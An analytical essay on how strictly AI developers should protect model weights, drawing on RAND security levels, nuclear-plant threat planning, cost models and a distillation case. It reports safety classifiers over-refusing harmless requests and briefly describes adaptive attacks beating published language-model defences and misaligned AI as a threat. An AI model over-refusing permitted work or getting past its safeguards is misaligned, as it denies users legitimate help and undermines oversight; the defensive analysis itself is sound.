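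Revising the threat also caused delays. The 2003 version took 21 months to write, and until it was finished the sites officially had to stop only the attackers described in 1999. The agency that runs the weapons sites largely suspended work on new security plans while it waited. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2005) found it uncertain whether five other sites would be ready for the 2004 threat on time, because their plans relied on an elite guard force that existed only as a concept.

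By 2008, annual spending on guards and physical security had risen by almost 60 per cent after inflation, to $862 million, according to GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2010). The Department of Energy's *Graded Security Protection (GSP) Policy* (2008) then replaced the 2005 threat. Only one site had finished preparing for the old threat, and most sites stopped work on it. While they studied the new policy, the sites had to keep meeting the 2003 requirements. The department had told Congress in 2007 that all of them could do so. The department had paid for several plans and completed few of them, though some of the abandoned work probably still improved security.

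Tougher fitness standards helped cause a 44-day strike by guards in 2007 at the Pantex Plant in Texas, where workers assemble and dismantle nuclear weapons. The guards feared that the new standards would end older guards' careers before they could retire. GAO notes that strikes can leave such sites vulnerable.

The department's most promising way to save money was to guard fewer places. It planned to move weapons material to fewer sites and convert some of it into less dangerous forms. This took longer than it should have because two offices couldn't agree on how to share the extra security costs at one laboratory. An AI developer can reduce the number of places it guards much more easily, by deleting copies of its weights that nobody needs.

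### What strict security costs an AI company

No AI company has published a measurement of how much high security slows its research. RAND expects SL4 to require "significantly more compromises on productivity, convenience, and efficiency" than the levels below it. At SL5, staff could not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix a critical fault. The measures that RAND's experts expected to harm productivity, collaboration and culture the most were the most controversial, and their estimates of that harm varied widely.

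RAND's 2026 report on protecting research ideas gives a better sense of daily work at each security level. The first two levels impose little burden and the third a noticeable one. At the fourth, researchers could work remotely only from approved fixed locations, would face strict rules on foreign travel and would have to report certain relationships. They could not use AI coding assistants that run on outside computers. The fifth level bans remote work on the protected ideas and includes living quarters on site. RAND expects security to conflict more with productivity for ideas than for model weights, because weights are files that a company can lock up without restricting every conversation.

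The SL5 draft's reliance on encrypted drives for large transfers could also make it impractical to train one model across several sites. A training run designed to combine results from its sites every 30 seconds could not do so if the company could carry drives between them only once a day. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning might work with daily exchanges, but call the idea speculative.

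Researchers have already reduced the need for such exchanges. In Google DeepMind's 2023 experiments with a method called DiLoCo, sites communicated 500 times less often and the model performed about as well. In this example, the same reduction would leave about six exchanges a day. The gap between six and one might be manageable, but the experiments used small models, so a company would have to test the method at full scale before relying on it.

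Limits on access also reduce the number of people who might notice a mistake. Suppose each researcher who can examine a model has a 2 per cent chance of spotting a particular flaw. If 100 people have access, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. With 20, it falls to about 33 per cent. Real researchers differ in skill and talk to one another, so these figures only illustrate the direction of the effect. RAND's strictest security level would also stop anyone from working in more than one of the most sensitive research areas. RAND acknowledges that this is especially hard in AI, where researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas.

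For AI companies, this downside is a matter of expert judgement, but the Energy Department experienced a version of it. After 2001, its independent oversight office initially cut back on mock attacks because the heightened alert already had guards working so much overtime. This made it harder for the department to find out whether its guards were any good.

### Refusals, shortcuts and misplaced attention

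Developers have more carefully measured how much legitimate use their safeguards block. Some use classifiers, separate AI models that screen requests and answers for dangerous material. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that such a system increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of real traffic and raised computing costs by 23.7 per cent. Anthropic's later paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), reported a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent on real traffic, at about one-fortieth of the computing cost of the classifier used for comparison.

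The first figure means about 3,800 extra refusals per million harmless requests, and the second about 500. The improvement shows that a developer can sometimes reduce these refusals without accepting more risk. But an average over all traffic doesn't show which users are refused most often. A biological weapons filter will almost never block someone asking for a recipe, but it might block a vaccine researcher every day. A developer therefore needs to measure refusals among biologists separately.

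The best evidence on workarounds comes from passwords. Many organisations used to make staff change their passwords every few months to lock out anyone who had stolen an old one. Yinqian Zhang, Fabian Monrose and Michael Reiter studied more than 7,700 accounts at a university in 2010 and found that people tended to make small, predictable changes. For 17 per cent of the accounts they examined, someone who knew the old password could have guessed the new one in fewer than five tries. The rule annoyed users and gave much less protection than its designers had assumed. The US standards agency NIST now tells organisations not to require routine changes.

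There are no comparable public figures for AI companies. Researchers who wait days for permission to copy a file will probably look for a quicker way, but nobody has shown how often this happens or how much it weakens security.

Misplaced attention is even harder to measure because it involves work that someone didn't do. RAND warns that an overly prescriptive framework can shift an organisation's attention from its own needs to a standard list. The delayed weapons purchase is one documented case. In another, inspectors found that some Energy Department sites had bought advanced weapons without adequately training guards to use them or including them in their response plans. An overbuilt biological laboratory whose owner can't afford to maintain it has much the same problem.

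### How much spending is worthwhile?

Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, two accounting professors, proposed a simple way to compare security spending with the harm it prevents in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002). Let L be the loss from a successful attack and v the probability of one if the company spends nothing extra. The expected loss is then vL. If the company spends z, the probability falls to S(z), and the company should choose the z that minimises

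S(z) × L + z.

The model assumes that each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the previous one. A company should therefore keep spending until the next dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss. Spending beyond that point still reduces risk, but costs more than it saves.

Gordon and Loeb studied two families of curves for S(z). In the first, the probability is v / (αz + 1)^β, where α and β describe how effective the spending is. In the second, each additional dollar cuts the remaining probability by the same proportion. They proved that for both families, the best amount to spend is never more than 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of the expected loss. This is an upper limit, and the best amount is often far below it, though people sometimes mistake it for a recommendation to spend 37 per cent.

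Suppose a company's expected loss from weight theft is $200 million, and spending z million dollars reduces it to 200 / (1 + z/10). The total cost is

200 / (1 + z/10) + z.

The next dollar prevents exactly one dollar of loss when 20 / (1 + z/10)² = 1. This gives 1 + z/10 = √20, or about 4.47, so the best z is about $35 million. That is 17 per cent of the expected loss. (For curves of this particular shape, the best share is never more than a quarter.)

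But the company has counted only its own losses. If thieves used the model to attack hospitals, the hospitals and their patients would bear most of the harm. Suppose that including harm to others makes the expected loss ten times larger, or $2 billion. The condition becomes 200 / (1 + z/10)² = 1, and the best z rises to about $131 million.

| Spending | Company's remaining expected loss | Company's total cost | Total cost including harm to others |
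|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $200 million | $200 million | $2,000 million |
| $35 million | $44 million | $79 million | $479 million |
| $74 million | $24 million | $98 million | $312 million |
| $131 million | $14 million | $145 million | $273 million |
| $200 million | $10 million | $210 million | $295 million |

The $74 million row is the 37 per cent limit for the company's own loss. Spending $131 million looks like overprotection to the company's shareholders, but it is the best choice for society. This gives a regulator a reason to demand more security than a company would choose. A regulator could still demand too much, since total costs are higher at $200 million than at $131 million even when everyone's losses count. A tenfold increase in the harm justifies less than four times the spending.

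The price of security in this calculation should include indirect costs such as lost research time, because leaving them out makes strict security look cheaper than it is. If every million dollars spent on security also costs the company a million in slower research, the condition becomes 20 / (1 + z/10)² = 2, and the best z falls from $35 million to about $22 million.

The model has several limitations. Nobody knows the real curve for weight theft, and the expected loss is a guess. The model covers a single period, so it can't show when to build a safeguard. It treats a certain loss of $1 million and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 billion as equally bad, though many people would pay extra to avoid the second. It also leaves out how attackers respond to defences. If a company blocks one route, its S(z) may fall and then rise as thieves find another.

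The 37 per cent limit also depends on the shape of the curve. Jan Willemson showed in 2006 that other curves can justify spending a larger share of the expected loss. One example is a measure that does nothing until it is complete. Suppose a secure facility costs $150 million and, once finished, reduces the expected loss from $200 million to $10 million. Building it uses 75 per cent of the original expected loss, but the total cost is $160 million, which is still less than $200 million. Some SL5 measures may be like this, since an attacker could still use any connection left in a nearly isolated network.

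### How long does secrecy last?

Keeping a model secret prevents misuse only until people can get a comparable model elsewhere. Once developers release the weights of an equally capable model, a criminal has little reason to steal the protected one. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average. Its 2024 estimate was closer to a year, so a company should check that its plan makes sense under both estimates.

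Suppose the $200 million expected loss is based on a stolen model giving thieves a year's advantage over the public, with harm building up evenly over that time. If the advantage lasts only three months, the expected loss is $50 million, and the best amount to spend falls from $35 million to about $12 million.

Slower research can also use up the lead that security is meant to protect. If strict measures make a company 10 per cent slower than its rivals, it loses about 1.2 months of progress each year. At that rate, a three-month lead would be gone in two and a half years.

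These calculations understate the value of security in some cases. A secure facility protects each new model, so its benefits continue even if each one is valuable for only a few months. Companies also use models internally before releasing them, so their real lead is longer than the one measured from public releases. Models with similar average scores may still differ in important ways, for example if the protected model is much better at designing viruses. The lag also depends on security, because it would shrink to almost nothing if thieves regularly stole and published the best models.

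The argument also applies mainly to theft for misuse. An open model elsewhere doesn't stop an attacker from tampering with a company's own model, and a rival state might want the company's unpublished research even if it already had a similar model. A company should therefore estimate separately how long each secret will remain valuable.

### When early spending is cheaper

The strongest case for building more protection than the current threat requires is that some measures cost much more to add later. The IAEA says governments may consider designing new facilities against a more capable attacker than the current assessment describes, because this could reduce the cost of upgrades once the facility is operating. The Energy Department took a similar approach to aircraft attacks in its 2003 threat specification. It expected designs for new facilities to include features that would limit the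 damage, but asked existing sites only to consider measures such as storing material differently.

Thiergart and colleagues make this argument for AI. Their task force wants companies to be able to adopt SL5, whether or not they eventually do. They say companies can't add secure buildings and specialised hardware at short notice. Chip features take years to develop, and a customer has to influence the design while the manufacturer is still working on the basic architecture.

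Preparing for a safeguard is much cheaper than installing it. Suppose a company is designing a data centre and thinks there is a 25 per cent chance it will eventually need to shield the building against eavesdropping. Shielding costs $20 million if built in from the start and $60 million if added later. The company could instead spend $3 million now on extra space and a suitable layout, which would reduce the cost of adding shielding later to $35 million.

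| Choice | Cost now | Expected later cost | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the shielding now | $20 million | $0 | $20 million |
| Prepare the building | $3 million | 0.25 × $35 million = $8.75 million | $11.75 million |
| Do nothing until it is needed | $0 | 0.25 × $60 million = $15 million | $15 million |

Preparing the building is the cheapest choice. Building the shielding now would be cheaper only if the chance of needing it were above about 49 per cent. The table leaves out the risk of theft while the company waits for construction, and a large enough risk would favour building now.

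The argument for early spending applies only to measures that are slow or expensive to add. A company might sensibly reserve space for a shielded room years in advance, but it can ban phones from that room on the day it opens.

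## Is it safer to plan for the strongest possible attacker?

To decide how much to spend on protection, a company has to estimate who will attack and how often. Supporters of maximal caution distrust such estimates when a mistake would be irreversible, so they would rather prepare for the strongest attacker they can imagine. Nobody can do that literally, so in practice most of them want AI companies to prepare for what RAND calls OC5 operations, which are the top-priority operations of the most capable states, even though these are rare.

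### Why a rare attacker might deserve the most protection

A bank can refund a stolen payment, but a company can't recall stolen weights. When losses are irreversible, rare disasters can also make up most of the expected loss. Suppose 99 thefts in 100 each cause a loss of 10 units, and the last causes a loss of 10,000. The average loss is

(0.99 × 10) + (0.01 × 10,000) = 109.9 units,

and the single disaster accounts for 91 per cent of it. A planner who had studied only ordinary thefts would put the average at 10 units, which is 11 times too low.

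RAND gives several reasons why its own assessment of the threat may also be too low. It assumes that security experts still don't know about some methods of attack, especially those that states use. Most intrusions by the most persistent groups go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. For example, American spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011, but the public learned this only from a newspaper report in 2013. An estimate based on detected attacks will therefore be too low, and the error will be largest for the best attackers.

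RAND mostly considers a foreign state working in secret. It warns that a company's weights would be much harder to protect in a country whose intelligence services carry out such operations at home.

A threat estimate can also shrink because whoever pays for protection would like the threat to be smaller. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, tells a story about this in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*. An investor asks a security professional to advise a company that is building drones to buy and sell goods. The investor wants her to begin with cheap suggestions because the head of the company fears that a competitor will reach the market first. She replies that the person in charge will probably try to "bargain down reality", and that an outside adviser will lose the argument. She thinks the company needs a founder who understands security. The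 story is fiction, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens, but the US Energy Department's "funding basis threat" was a real case of cost influencing an official threat estimate.

### Security mindset

Yudkowsky's essays build on an idea from the security expert Bruce Schneier. In *The Security Mindset*, Schneier (2008) recalls opening an ant farm that came with a card for ordering the ants. His friend was surprised that a company would send live ants to a customer, but Schneier found it more interesting that the company would send them to anyone he named.

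In *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), published by MIRI, the AI research institute where he works, Yudkowsky calls this habit of imagining attacks and blocking them "ordinary paranoia". He considers it essential but easier than the other half of the skill, which is defending against mistakes in one's own assumptions.

His main example is a file of users' passwords. An ordinary designer might encrypt the file and hide the key elsewhere on the computer. A better designer stores only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that the computer can check but can't turn back into the password, so she no longer has to assume that nobody will read the file. Hiding seven keys in seven places would help much less, because someone who has found two of them has probably found a way to get around the arrangement.

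This kind of caution doesn't always require more safeguards. The hash is simpler and safer than seven hidden keys. Similarly, a company that gives its staff no way to copy the weights has less need to guess how many employees a foreign state could bribe.

Yudkowsky also explains why designers shouldn't dismiss a flaw because random inputs are unlikely to trigger it. A program that accepts one kilobyte of input has about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave, random inputs arriving at a billion a second would not hit one before the end of the universe. An intelligent attacker who understands the program might still find one.

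He applies the same reasoning to an AI system that improves itself overnight. He would prefer its developers to make it stop after a set amount of improvement and wait for a person to check it, so that their safety doesn't depend on estimating how fast it might improve and whether they would have time to react.

### A national effort to reach SL5

Sella Nevo, first author of RAND's 2024 report, argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that companies won't build enough protection without help, for two reasons. First, companies bear only part of the harm from an attack. For instance, if a foreign state hid a flaw in a model to exploit during a war, the developer's profits wouldn't suffer in peacetime. Second, companies compete closely, so one that spends heavily on security falls behind if the others don't.

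He proposes a programme led by the White House and divided into five areas.

| Area | Examples of what the government would do |
|---|---|
| Software | Audit the programs AI companies depend on, and develop ways to rewrite insecure parts |
| Hardware | Share anti-tampering technology, fund more secure chips and map the supply chain |
| Staff | Develop background checks and protect people whom a foreign state might threaten |
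| Facilities | Build small prototypes, then full-scale SL5 data centres |
| Shared operations | Collect intelligence on threats to AI companies and stage mock attacks every quarter |

The full-scale data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them with private partners, as it does with the Energy Department's national laboratories. The prototypes would run models but not train them. In an emergency, they could also house a model that turned out to be dangerous after training.

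Nevo wants the country to have the option of SL5, but he doesn't ask companies to adopt it now. He thinks that if national security depended on protecting AI systems from foreign states tomorrow, the United States would still be years away from being able to do it. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) make a similar case in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, arguing that the government must take responsibility for the security of the leading AI companies rather than leave it to them as a business decision.

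Thiergart and colleagues say that defences against a state overlap substantially with defences against a misaligned AI system. If they are right, money spent on SL5 would help protect against misaligned AI as well as against state thieves, who are rare.

### What the critics say

Critics are right that nobody can design or test a defence against an unlimited attacker, but the more careful supporters of caution don't try to. Even the attacker in the SL5 draft has a limited staff and budget. In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) recommend starting with the losses an owner wants to prevent and considering particular threats later, but they still specify a nation-state attacker.

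Yudkowsky's method leads to a limited attacker as well. In the first essay, he advises designers to write down the facts that a system's safety depends on, and then ask whether they believe them. One such fact might be that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy, which makes it as hard to guess as a random choice among 2⁵⁰ possibilities. Another might be that no attacker can make more than a trillion guesses. Together, these give the attacker a chance of

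10¹² / 2⁵⁰ ≈ 0.0009, or about 1 in 1,100.

The figure of a trillion guesses depends on how often the system accepts a guess, how long the attacker keeps trying and how many connections they can open. He suggests one guess a second on each connection, for less than a month, over fewer than 300,000 connections, which gives at most about 780 billion guesses. If an attacker could open 300 million connections, the chance would rise to about 69 per cent. His list of beliefs is a small threat specification, and a colleague who disagrees with one line can recalculate the result.

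The second objection is that some systems can't have the highest level of protection today. RAND thought in 2024 that SL5 was out of reach, but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that developers could already use proven technology to build SL5 facilities for running finished models. These facilities would have limited connections, fixed software and few people allowed inside. They might suit a government agency or an emergency service, but researchers who change their software every day and companies with millions of online customers would struggle to use them.

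A strict supporter of caution could reply that nobody should build a model they can't protect. The security professional in Yudkowsky's story takes a similar view, saying that the world would be better off without the drone company. This position is consistent, and it may be right if a theft could be catastrophic. But a company that has already decided to build the model still has to choose which attackers to stop first.

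Critics also worry that work on rare attacks leaves common ones open. RAND describes a breach at LastPass, a password storage company, that began with a software flaw for which a fix had been available for more than two years. Criminals using a program called SamSam had reportedly made $5.9 million by 2018 from attacks that relied on flaws known since 2010 to 2012. None of these attacks required a state's abilities. In *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe* (2010), Schneier warns that worst-case thinking causes "a certain blindness".

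Yudkowsky says "you have to do both", because users' weak passwords don't make a government's attack any less dangerous. He is right about the threats, but a company has a limited number of security engineers. RAND generally advises companies to have mature safeguards at one level before investing in the next. Companies that need several levels within a few years should start the slowest measures early and in parallel.

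The leading companies apparently have not finished the lower levels. In December 2026, the Financial Times reported that outside reviews placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the reviews and said RAND had conducted them without access to Anthropic's internal systems. But in August the company had acknowledged that no frontier developer, itself included, had good enough security against sophisticated insiders and states using new methods of attack. Supporters of caution could be right that this proves companies underinvest, and their critics could also be right that a company without a complete SL3 should finish it before worrying about SL5.

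A reader who had worked in fraud prevention raised a broader objection in the comments on Yudkowsky's second essay. Banks could lose less money to fraud if they followed all of their security experts' advice, but they accept the losses because they are a tiny part of their costs. This makes sense for losses that are small, frequent and refundable, and Yudkowsky thinks it's reasonable to fix flaws as they appear in software that can't destroy anything important. But a company may not get a second chance after the theft of a dangerous model, so it can't rely on learning from its losses the way a bank learns from many small frauds.

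### Criminals or a state?

The answer depends heavily on how often each attacker tries and how much defences reduce its chance of success, as an invented example shows. Criminals try to steal a company's model in 50 per cent of years and succeed in 40 per cent of attempts. Spending 20 units a year on defences against them cuts their success rate to 5 per cent. A state tries in 5 per cent of years and succeeds in 80 per cent of attempts, and spending 100 units a year on defences against it cuts its success rate to 60 per cent. Each kind of spending affects only one attacker, and every theft causes a loss of 1.

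| Yearly spending | Expected loss to criminals | Expected loss to the state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 | 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 | 0.24 |
| 20 units against criminals | 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 | 0.04 | 0.065 |
| 100 units against the state | 0.2 | 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03 | 0.23 |
| 120 units against both | 0.025 | 0.03 | 0.055 |

The company that prepares only for the state spends five times as much as the one that prepares only for criminals, and its expected loss is about three and a half times as high. Its odds against the state are better, but its expected loss is higher because it is still open to attack by criminals, who are more likely to try.

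The result changes if the state would do more harm with the model. Let a theft by the state be k times as harmful as a theft by criminals. Preparing only for the state is then the better choice if

0.2 + 0.03k < 0.025 + 0.04k,

which is true when k is greater than 17.5. A criminal group might sell the model or use it for fraud, while a state might use it to speed up its weapons research, so a ratio above 17.5 is quite possible.

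RAND's levels are cumulative, so a real company wouldn't face this exact choice. An SL5 programme would include the defences against criminals, and the company would be deciding whether to spend another 100 units after the first 20. That extra spending prevents 0.01 thefts a year, or one a century. If a unit is $1 million, the extra spending is worthwhile when a theft by the state would do more than $10 billion of harm. The first 20 units prevent 0.175 thefts a year and are worthwhile if a theft by criminals would do more than about $114 million of harm.

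The example uses a rather pessimistic estimate of how well defences work against states. If the 100 units cut the state's success rate to 20 per cent instead of 60, they would prevent 0.03 thefts a year, and the $10 billion would fall to about $3.3 billion. Some of those defences would also stop criminals, which would lower the figure further.

### What would change people's minds?

Much of the disagreement is about how bad the worst theft would be. Someone who thinks a stolen model could help kill a million people will consider $10 billion a low threshold, while someone who thinks a thief would gain only a few months' lead over models that anyone can download may doubt that the harm would ever reach it. RAND counts two past leaks, of models from Meta and Mistral. Neither led to a known catastrophe, but both models were far weaker than current ones, so the leaks don't show how much harm a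 theft could do now. Testing what people can do with a copy of the model without safeguards would provide better evidence. The case for SL5 would be much stronger if the model could automate AI research or help a small group make a weapon, and weaker if an open model with the same abilities had been available for a year and done little harm.

People also disagree about how far to trust threat estimates. In the example, suppose defenders notice only one in ten of the state's attempts, so a state that seems to try in 5 per cent of years really tries in 50 per cent. Preparing only for the state would then be better if its thefts were more than 1.75 times as harmful, rather than 17.5 times. The harm needed to justify the extra 100 units would fall from $10 billion to $1 billion. Hidden attacks, which RAND warns about, could therefore reverse the decision.

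But the same warning could justify almost any number, because nobody can count attacks that nobody has noticed. Investigators eventually discover some old attacks, so they can check past estimates by comparing what experts believed ten years ago with what states were doing at the time. If the old estimates were usually far too low, planners should raise the current ones.

The mock attacks that Nevo proposes would give faster answers. Teams from American intelligence agencies and the military would use methods that commercial testers can't match, including physical break-ins and stolen staff logins. Repeated failures against a company with SL3 protection would support the experts who think SL3 is enough. If the teams got through every defence the company could build, that would support the experts who think no system can seriously hinder such an attacker, and the money might do more good elsewhere.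 Either result would be more convincing than the arguments in the current dispute between Anthropic and its outside reviewers, who are judging from different amounts of information.

A company might not be able to add protection in time. Yudkowsky thinks designers can't add security afterwards. In his second essay, he estimates that a secure version of a new kind of system takes at least 50 per cent or two years longer to develop, whichever is less, and calls this very optimistic. He accepts that a company can leave some of the work until later if it has a written plan with dates. He expects the plan to be wrong, but writing it down helps the company notice which of its beliefs were false.

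A company can measure some of this by moving one model into an isolated facility as a rehearsal. It can wait if the move takes three months and dangerous abilities usually become apparent a year in advance, but if the facility takes three years to build and the warning is six months, it has to start long before anyone can show that the threat is real.

Standards bodies are working on protection against both weaker and stronger attackers. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, scheduled talks on an SL3 standard and on SL5 for the same session of a July workshop. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, for which the research institute IAPS consulted 21 experts, proposes a standard that starts with current good practice and later advances to protection against sophisticated states. This is a sensible compromise as long as companies don't leave the measures that take longest to put in place until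 the last phase.

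## What happens when the specified threat is wrong or out of date?

A company can meet every requirement of a security standard and still lose its model weights if the standard describes the wrong attacker. People who write threat specifications have left out attackers who were expensive to stop, relied on an old estimate of a known danger, described attackers who hardly exist, and guarded one route while somebody used another. Each mistake has a well-known case in which people later tried to correct it.

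### Leaving out attackers who cost too much to stop

After September 11, 2001, the NRC's threat specialists began rewriting the design basis threat for nuclear power plants. In January 2003, they sent a draft to the industry, other federal agencies and the affected states. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, objected to the size of the vehicle bomb, several weapons, and including an insider who would use violence.

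Some of these objections were about the threat and others were about cost. The institute thought a bomb that large was improbable and that the authorities would probably detect it. It also pointed out that some sites didn't have enough land to keep a vehicle at a safe distance. It said defending against one of the weapons would cost each site between $1 million and $7 million at first, and up to $2 million a year afterwards.

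According to GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), the specialists then cut the bomb to the size the industry had proposed and removed several weapons. They kept the violent insider and one weapon that terrorists had used widely since the 1970s. The commissioners removed that weapon and one other, reduced the weight each attacker could carry, and allowed plants to reduce the insider threat by screening employees.

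NRC officials told GAO that the staff made the changes because of further analysis of the intelligence and of which defences were reasonable. That may be true, since terrorists had rarely used bombs as large as the one in the draft, and the staff kept the insider in the threat. But to finish sooner, the NRC had the same specialists study the intelligence and hear the objections at the same time, so outsiders could not tell whether the intelligence or the objections had changed their minds. At comparable sites, the Energy Department, which exchanged information with the NRC, planned for several weapons that the NRC left out.

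The commissioners had based their own changes on what a private guard force could reasonably be expected to stop. GAO accepted that this was their decision, but found that they had no explicit criteria for making it. It recommended that the NRC write criteria and keep its threat specialists away from the industry while they assessed the threat.

The NRC adopted the second recommendation. GAO later recorded that the specialists now give senior managers an initial assessment before they hear from the industry, and that a different branch evaluates the industry's comments first. GAO also marked its request for criteria as implemented, citing the 2007 threat rule. That is a generous reading, because the NRC says in the rule that detailed criteria would be "unduly restrictive".

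In the same rule, the NRC denies that cost defines the threat, and says the law forbids it to consider cost when deciding how much protection is adequate. It bases the threat partly on the weapons that private guards can legally use. It does let cost influence how plants carry out the rule. Confidential guidance describes how they do so, and also contains details such as the attackers' weapons. A federal appeals court upheld the rule, reasoning that "adequate protection" does not mean "absolute protection", according to Courthouse News. The ruling left open who would stop the attackers the rule excludes.

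A threat document can reduce this problem by describing both the attacker the evidence supports and the attacker the operator must stop. The IAEA's procedure makes this possible by treating policy adjustments as a separate task. If the first attacker has a weapon that the second lacks, the government can see that it, rather than the operator, has to deal with that weapon.

### A wave much higher than the plant was ready for

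The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan faced a tsunami, which doesn't adapt to defences as an attacker does, so the engineers only had to estimate how high the water might come. After 2002, they raised their estimate to 5.7 metres. On March 11, 2011, the water reached about 14 to 15 metres above the plant's reference level, according to *Result of the investigation on Tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station* by TEPCO, the plant's operator. TEPCO found that the water was 4 to 5 metres deep around most of the seaward side of the main buildings. The flood knocked out nearly all of the plant's backup power, cooling failed, and three reactor cores melted.

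An IAEA expert mission to Japan that year found "insufficient defence-in-depth provisions for tsunami hazards". Defence in depth means having further layers of protection in case the first one fails. The plant had several backup generators, but one flood could disable most of them, so they were little use as separate layers.

TEPCO's threat specification was out of date, but the company already had a much better figure. In 2008, its own engineers warned it that a trial calculation based on a different earthquake model had produced a wave of up to 15.7 metres at the site. TEPCO asked for more study and did not build new defences in time. International Business Times reported that the IAEA's final report criticised both Japan and TEPCO for failing to act on known warnings.

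American regulators responded with orders in 2012 and later with a permanent rule, NRC's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019). World Nuclear News' *NRC issues final rule on Fukushima lessons* explains that plants must be able to cool the reactor core and the used fuel after an event that disables all normal and emergency power and the usual means of removing heat. Because the rule specifies what a plant loses, the plant has to be ready for a power failure whether the cause is a flood, an earthquake or something nobody predicted. This is a good way to plan when people have reason to distrust their forecasts.

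But emergency pumps are useless if they are under water too, so the plant still needs a realistic flood estimate to decide where to keep them. After Fukushima, the NRC had told plants to recalculate their flood and earthquake hazards. About two-thirds of American plants turned out to face flood hazards beyond what they were originally designed for, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Guts a Critical Safety Regulation*. An earlier version of the rule would have required plants to address the new estimates, but the final version dropped that requirement, Power Magazine reported.

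The commissioners split three to two. The majority argued that the NRC was already addressing the new estimates site by site. In a memorandum, the NRC told its staff to use existing procedures to decide whether any plant's licence should change. Commissioner Burns objected that the final rule would "significantly weaken" the agency's most lasting response to Fukushima, according to Exchange Monitor's *Divided NRC Approves Post-Fukushima Nuclear Safety Rule*.

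The majority was right that no single rule could set the height of every flood wall. But under its approach, a plant's operator can discover that the plant's design is inadequate without automatically having to act, which is uncomfortably similar to TEPCO's position in 2008.

### A precise attacker who rarely exists

Researchers who defended image classifiers against adversarial examples usually assumed that an attacker would make changes too small for a person to notice. Hundreds of papers made this assumption, and many presented such attacks as a security problem.

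In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues looked for a real setting in which an attacker would have to make an altered image look identical to the original, and found no convincing one. Papers often gave the example of someone altering a stop sign to confuse a self-driving car. Such a person could knock the sign over instead, and a car also has to cope with signs that have blown down in the wind. The researchers objected to calling work on tiny changes to images security research, but not to using it to learn how classifiers work.

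A defence designed for the wrong attacker can even help the right one. Suppose a classifier mislabels 5 per cent of ordinary photographs. Training it to resist tiny changes often makes it less accurate on ordinary images, so suppose the defended version mislabels 13 per cent. Someone who is free to submit any photograph, and only wants one mistake, needs an average of

1 / 0.05 = 20 attempts against the original, and 1 / 0.13 ≈ 8 against the defended version.

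The defended classifier would score better in the papers and do worse against this person, who doesn't have to alter anything.

Testing has since become broader. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) measured how well classifiers work on images with 15 kinds of ordinary damage, such as blur, noise and fog, each at five levels of severity. Testers of language models usually check whether an attacker can get a forbidden result with any wording, without limiting how far the request may differ from some original.

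Testers also now try harder to adapt their attacks to each defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tuned attacks to each of 12 published defences for language models. The attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Those papers had assumed an attacker who would not change methods in response to the defence.

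With the broader tests, researchers give up some precision to study more likely attackers. They can sometimes prove mathematically that a defence works against changes of a fixed size, but nobody can prove that a model will withstand every possible request.

### Copying a model without stealing the file

Even if a developer keeps its model's weights perfectly secure, a rival could reproduce much of what the model can do by training on its answers, a technique called distillation. On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web, 2026).

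According to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique when the two governments held talks in July. Distillation is indeed common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use to build competing models in their terms of service. A general defense of the technique doesn't settle whether these six companies broke those terms.

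People also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason those models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Neither side has published a measurement, which would require comparing models trained with and without answers from American models.

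The arithmetic explains why weight security is no help here. Suppose a rival wants 10 million answers, each about 4 kilobytes long. That comes to

10,000,000 × 4 kilobytes = 40 gigabytes,

or 2 per cent of the size of a 2-terabyte model. If the rival collects the answers over 100 days, it needs 0.4 gigabytes a day. For a company that sends its customers 1 terabyte of text a day, this is 0.04 per cent of ordinary traffic. A limit on outgoing data can't block it without blocking the customers as well, and the hardware that protects the weights never detects anything wrong, because the weights haven't moved.

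A developer can correct the specification by listing the model's abilities as a separate asset and describing the attacker as a customer, or as thousands of accounts that appear to be separate customers. It can then check who its customers are and look for accounts that act together. This work is unfinished. Libon and colleagues found that the verdict on a technical defence can depend on which attacker the tester assumes.

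Weight security is still worth having, because a thief with the weights gets the whole model, while a distilled model is usually an imperfect imitation. But a government that relies only on stopping theft to preserve its lead over rivals has specified the threat too narrowly.

### How often should someone review the threat?

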